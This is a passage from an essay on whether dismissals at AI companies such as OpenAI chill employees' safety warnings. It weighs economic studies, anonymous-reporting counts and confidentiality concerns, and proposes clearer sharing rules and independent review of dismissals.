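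Economists have got around this problem by studying events that reduced the income employees lose when they are dismissed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits, which reduce this loss without making the workplace more dangerous. If complaints then increase, the likely reason is that fear of losing their jobs had kept some employees from complaining.

Complaints to the safety regulator did increase. So did the number of violations and penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their poorer employee relations and weaker internal controls and monitoring.

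This is the best evidence that fear of retaliation suppresses true warnings, though it comes from very different jobs. Unemployment benefits matter to a warehouse worker, but in California they were at most $450 a week in 2024, or $11,700 over the usual 26 weeks, which is about 1% of $1 million in equity. The employees in the study were also making legally protected complaints to a regulator about physical safety, not sending a planning document to researchers.

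Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also studied changes in the cost of dismissal, whereas a colleague's dismissal can change how likely employees think their own is. Both affect the expected loss, so people who respond to one should respond to the other, but the study cannot show how much OpenAI or Meta employees raised their estimates of the risk, if at all.

Legal protection seems to matter as well. Many US states have adopted an exception to at-will employment that forbids firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury at work. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that the exception substantially reduced injuries. Some of that reduction may come from compensation claims, which make accidents expensive for employers, rather than whistleblowing. Still, the legal gaps that probably left Aschenbrenner's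 memo unprotected could make AI employees more cautious if they know about them.

The research suggests that the OpenAI dismissals probably had some chilling effect. Its size is unknown because nobody is known to have asked staff at OpenAI or Meta the same questions before and after the dismissals.

### Signs that employees kept speaking

The dismissals may have silenced some critics, but many others still spoke out. In September 2024, Saunders testified to the Senate about OpenAI's security. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

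Some employees kept talking after the dismissals of October 2026. The following month, more than two dozen people told Axios that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

This is good evidence against a complete chill, but it cannot rule out a partial one, because AI became much more capable over these years and more employees had something to worry about. If 100 people would have spoken out had they not been afraid, and only 60 did, the public would not know about the other 40. Saunders had also left OpenAI before he testified, so the company could no longer dismiss him.

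Whether insiders speak anonymously may reveal more than how many speak. AIWI has documented 6 named cases and 16 anonymous ones at AI companies, and found that anonymous reporting far outpaced public disclosure over a single year. In most of the anonymous cases, insiders went mainly through the press, and the number involved ranged from one to more than 30. Employees may prefer anonymity for privacy or other reasons, but fear of punishment is an obvious one.

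Anonymity does not always protect employees who disagree. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT to find the source of a leak. It could read internal messages, email and documents and compare them with press reports. Such a tool could deter leakers, but it might also worry employees who have only written criticism that the company permits, because the leaker may have used the same phrases or opened the same files.

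### The case for firm rules

AI companies hold secrets that are worth stealing. Aschenbrenner himself argued in the security memo that OpenAI didn't guard its secrets well enough, and he told Patel that a race in which companies instantly leaked everything, including model weights, would be "incredibly rough for safety". A company that followed his advice would have to punish real leaks. Executives also fear that a broad right to speak would let staff give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

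If a dismissal prevents the theft of an important training method, it may be worth discouraging some criticism. But a company can deter theft without leaving its rules vague. An engineer who knows exactly which files he must not copy has as much reason to leave them alone as one who fears breaking a vague rule. If OpenAI did formally warn an employee for writing to directors, the warning did nothing to keep secrets from foreign spies.

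Companies also say that they protect people who raise concerns, and OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for doing so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, published answers from four companies in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). All four said that their policies cover reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. The institute also knew of no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation incident at OpenAI between summer and November 2025 (*Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record*, 2025).

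A promise in a policy reassures employees only if they believe the company will keep it. A few months without public disputes could mean that OpenAI treated its critics well, that they had stopped complaining, or that disputes stayed private.

OpenAI's promises to outside evaluators were hard to reconcile with its later conduct. In September 2026 Altman called it "a great idea" to give evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers two days later. Koch and both co-authors campaign for or advise whistleblowers, and they assume more about OpenAI's motives than the public evidence shows. Still, an employee who has to deal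 with evaluators could reasonably wonder how much the company wants her to tell them. The dismissed researchers also warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

### How employees could tell a leak case from retaliation

The easiest improvement would be to explain dismissals in more detail. In April 2024, OpenAI could have told its staff that it had dismissed a researcher for sending a planning document outside the company without approval. It could also have said which rule this broke and whether an earlier warning had affected the penalty, without naming him or repeating the confidential information. Employees could then have compared the offence with their own conduct.

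An employer hiding its real motive can also write a convincing explanation, so reasons help most when employees can check part of them, such as the date of the rule. If the company adopted the rule only after the employee shared the document, his colleagues have good reason to be suspicious.

Companies therefore need written rules on sharing before anyone breaks them. A useful rule would list what may never leave the company, such as weights, model designs and unreleased planning dates, and which outside researchers may receive drafts. It would also name someone who can approve a borderline document within a few days. Under such a rule, Aschenbrenner could have asked about the 2027–2028 line before sending it. If he hadn't asked, OpenAI would have had a much clearer case against him.

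The rule should include a separate statement that employees may write to directors, with instructions for doing so. Otherwise, staff who read a strict policy on documents may assume that it also restricts writing to the board.

Employees also need to know what they can tell outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees with confidentiality agreements may censor themselves for fear of breaching them. It recommends that companies explain what those agreements cover, specify what employees should share with reviewers, and offer private, credibly anonymous interviews. If OpenAI had given Korbak a written list of what he could tell METR, both sides could now refer to it.

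Clear rules still leave employees wondering whether managers enforce them consistently. Companies could publish yearly totals of how many people they dismissed for leaking and how many of those had recently raised a concern. Suppose 5% of a company's staff raise a formal concern in a given year and it dismisses 20 people for leaking. If the two were unrelated, about one of the 20 would have raised a concern. The probability of six or more having done so by chance would be less than one in a thousand.

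That would still not prove retaliation, since people who raise concerns may also talk more to outsiders. The test also fails for small numbers, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed two people in April 2024 and three in October 2026, far too few to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence statistically.

The best safeguard in cases like these would be an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge, who could read the document, the messages between managers, and the files of employees who had done similar things. The reviewer could then publish brief findings on whether the information was confidential, whether a rule forbade sharing it, and whether others had received the same penalty. The company's secrets would stay private, and colleagues would no longer have to choose between two unsupported accounts.

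A reviewer whom managers choose, pay and can replace might come to see disputes their way, and employees would have little reason to trust the result. Independent directors could appoint the reviewer instead, for a fixed term, and the dismissed employee could have the right to submit evidence. A full review of every dismissal would be slow and expensive, so a company might reasonably limit reviews to employees who had raised a concern within the previous year or so, which by his own account would have included Aschenbrenner.
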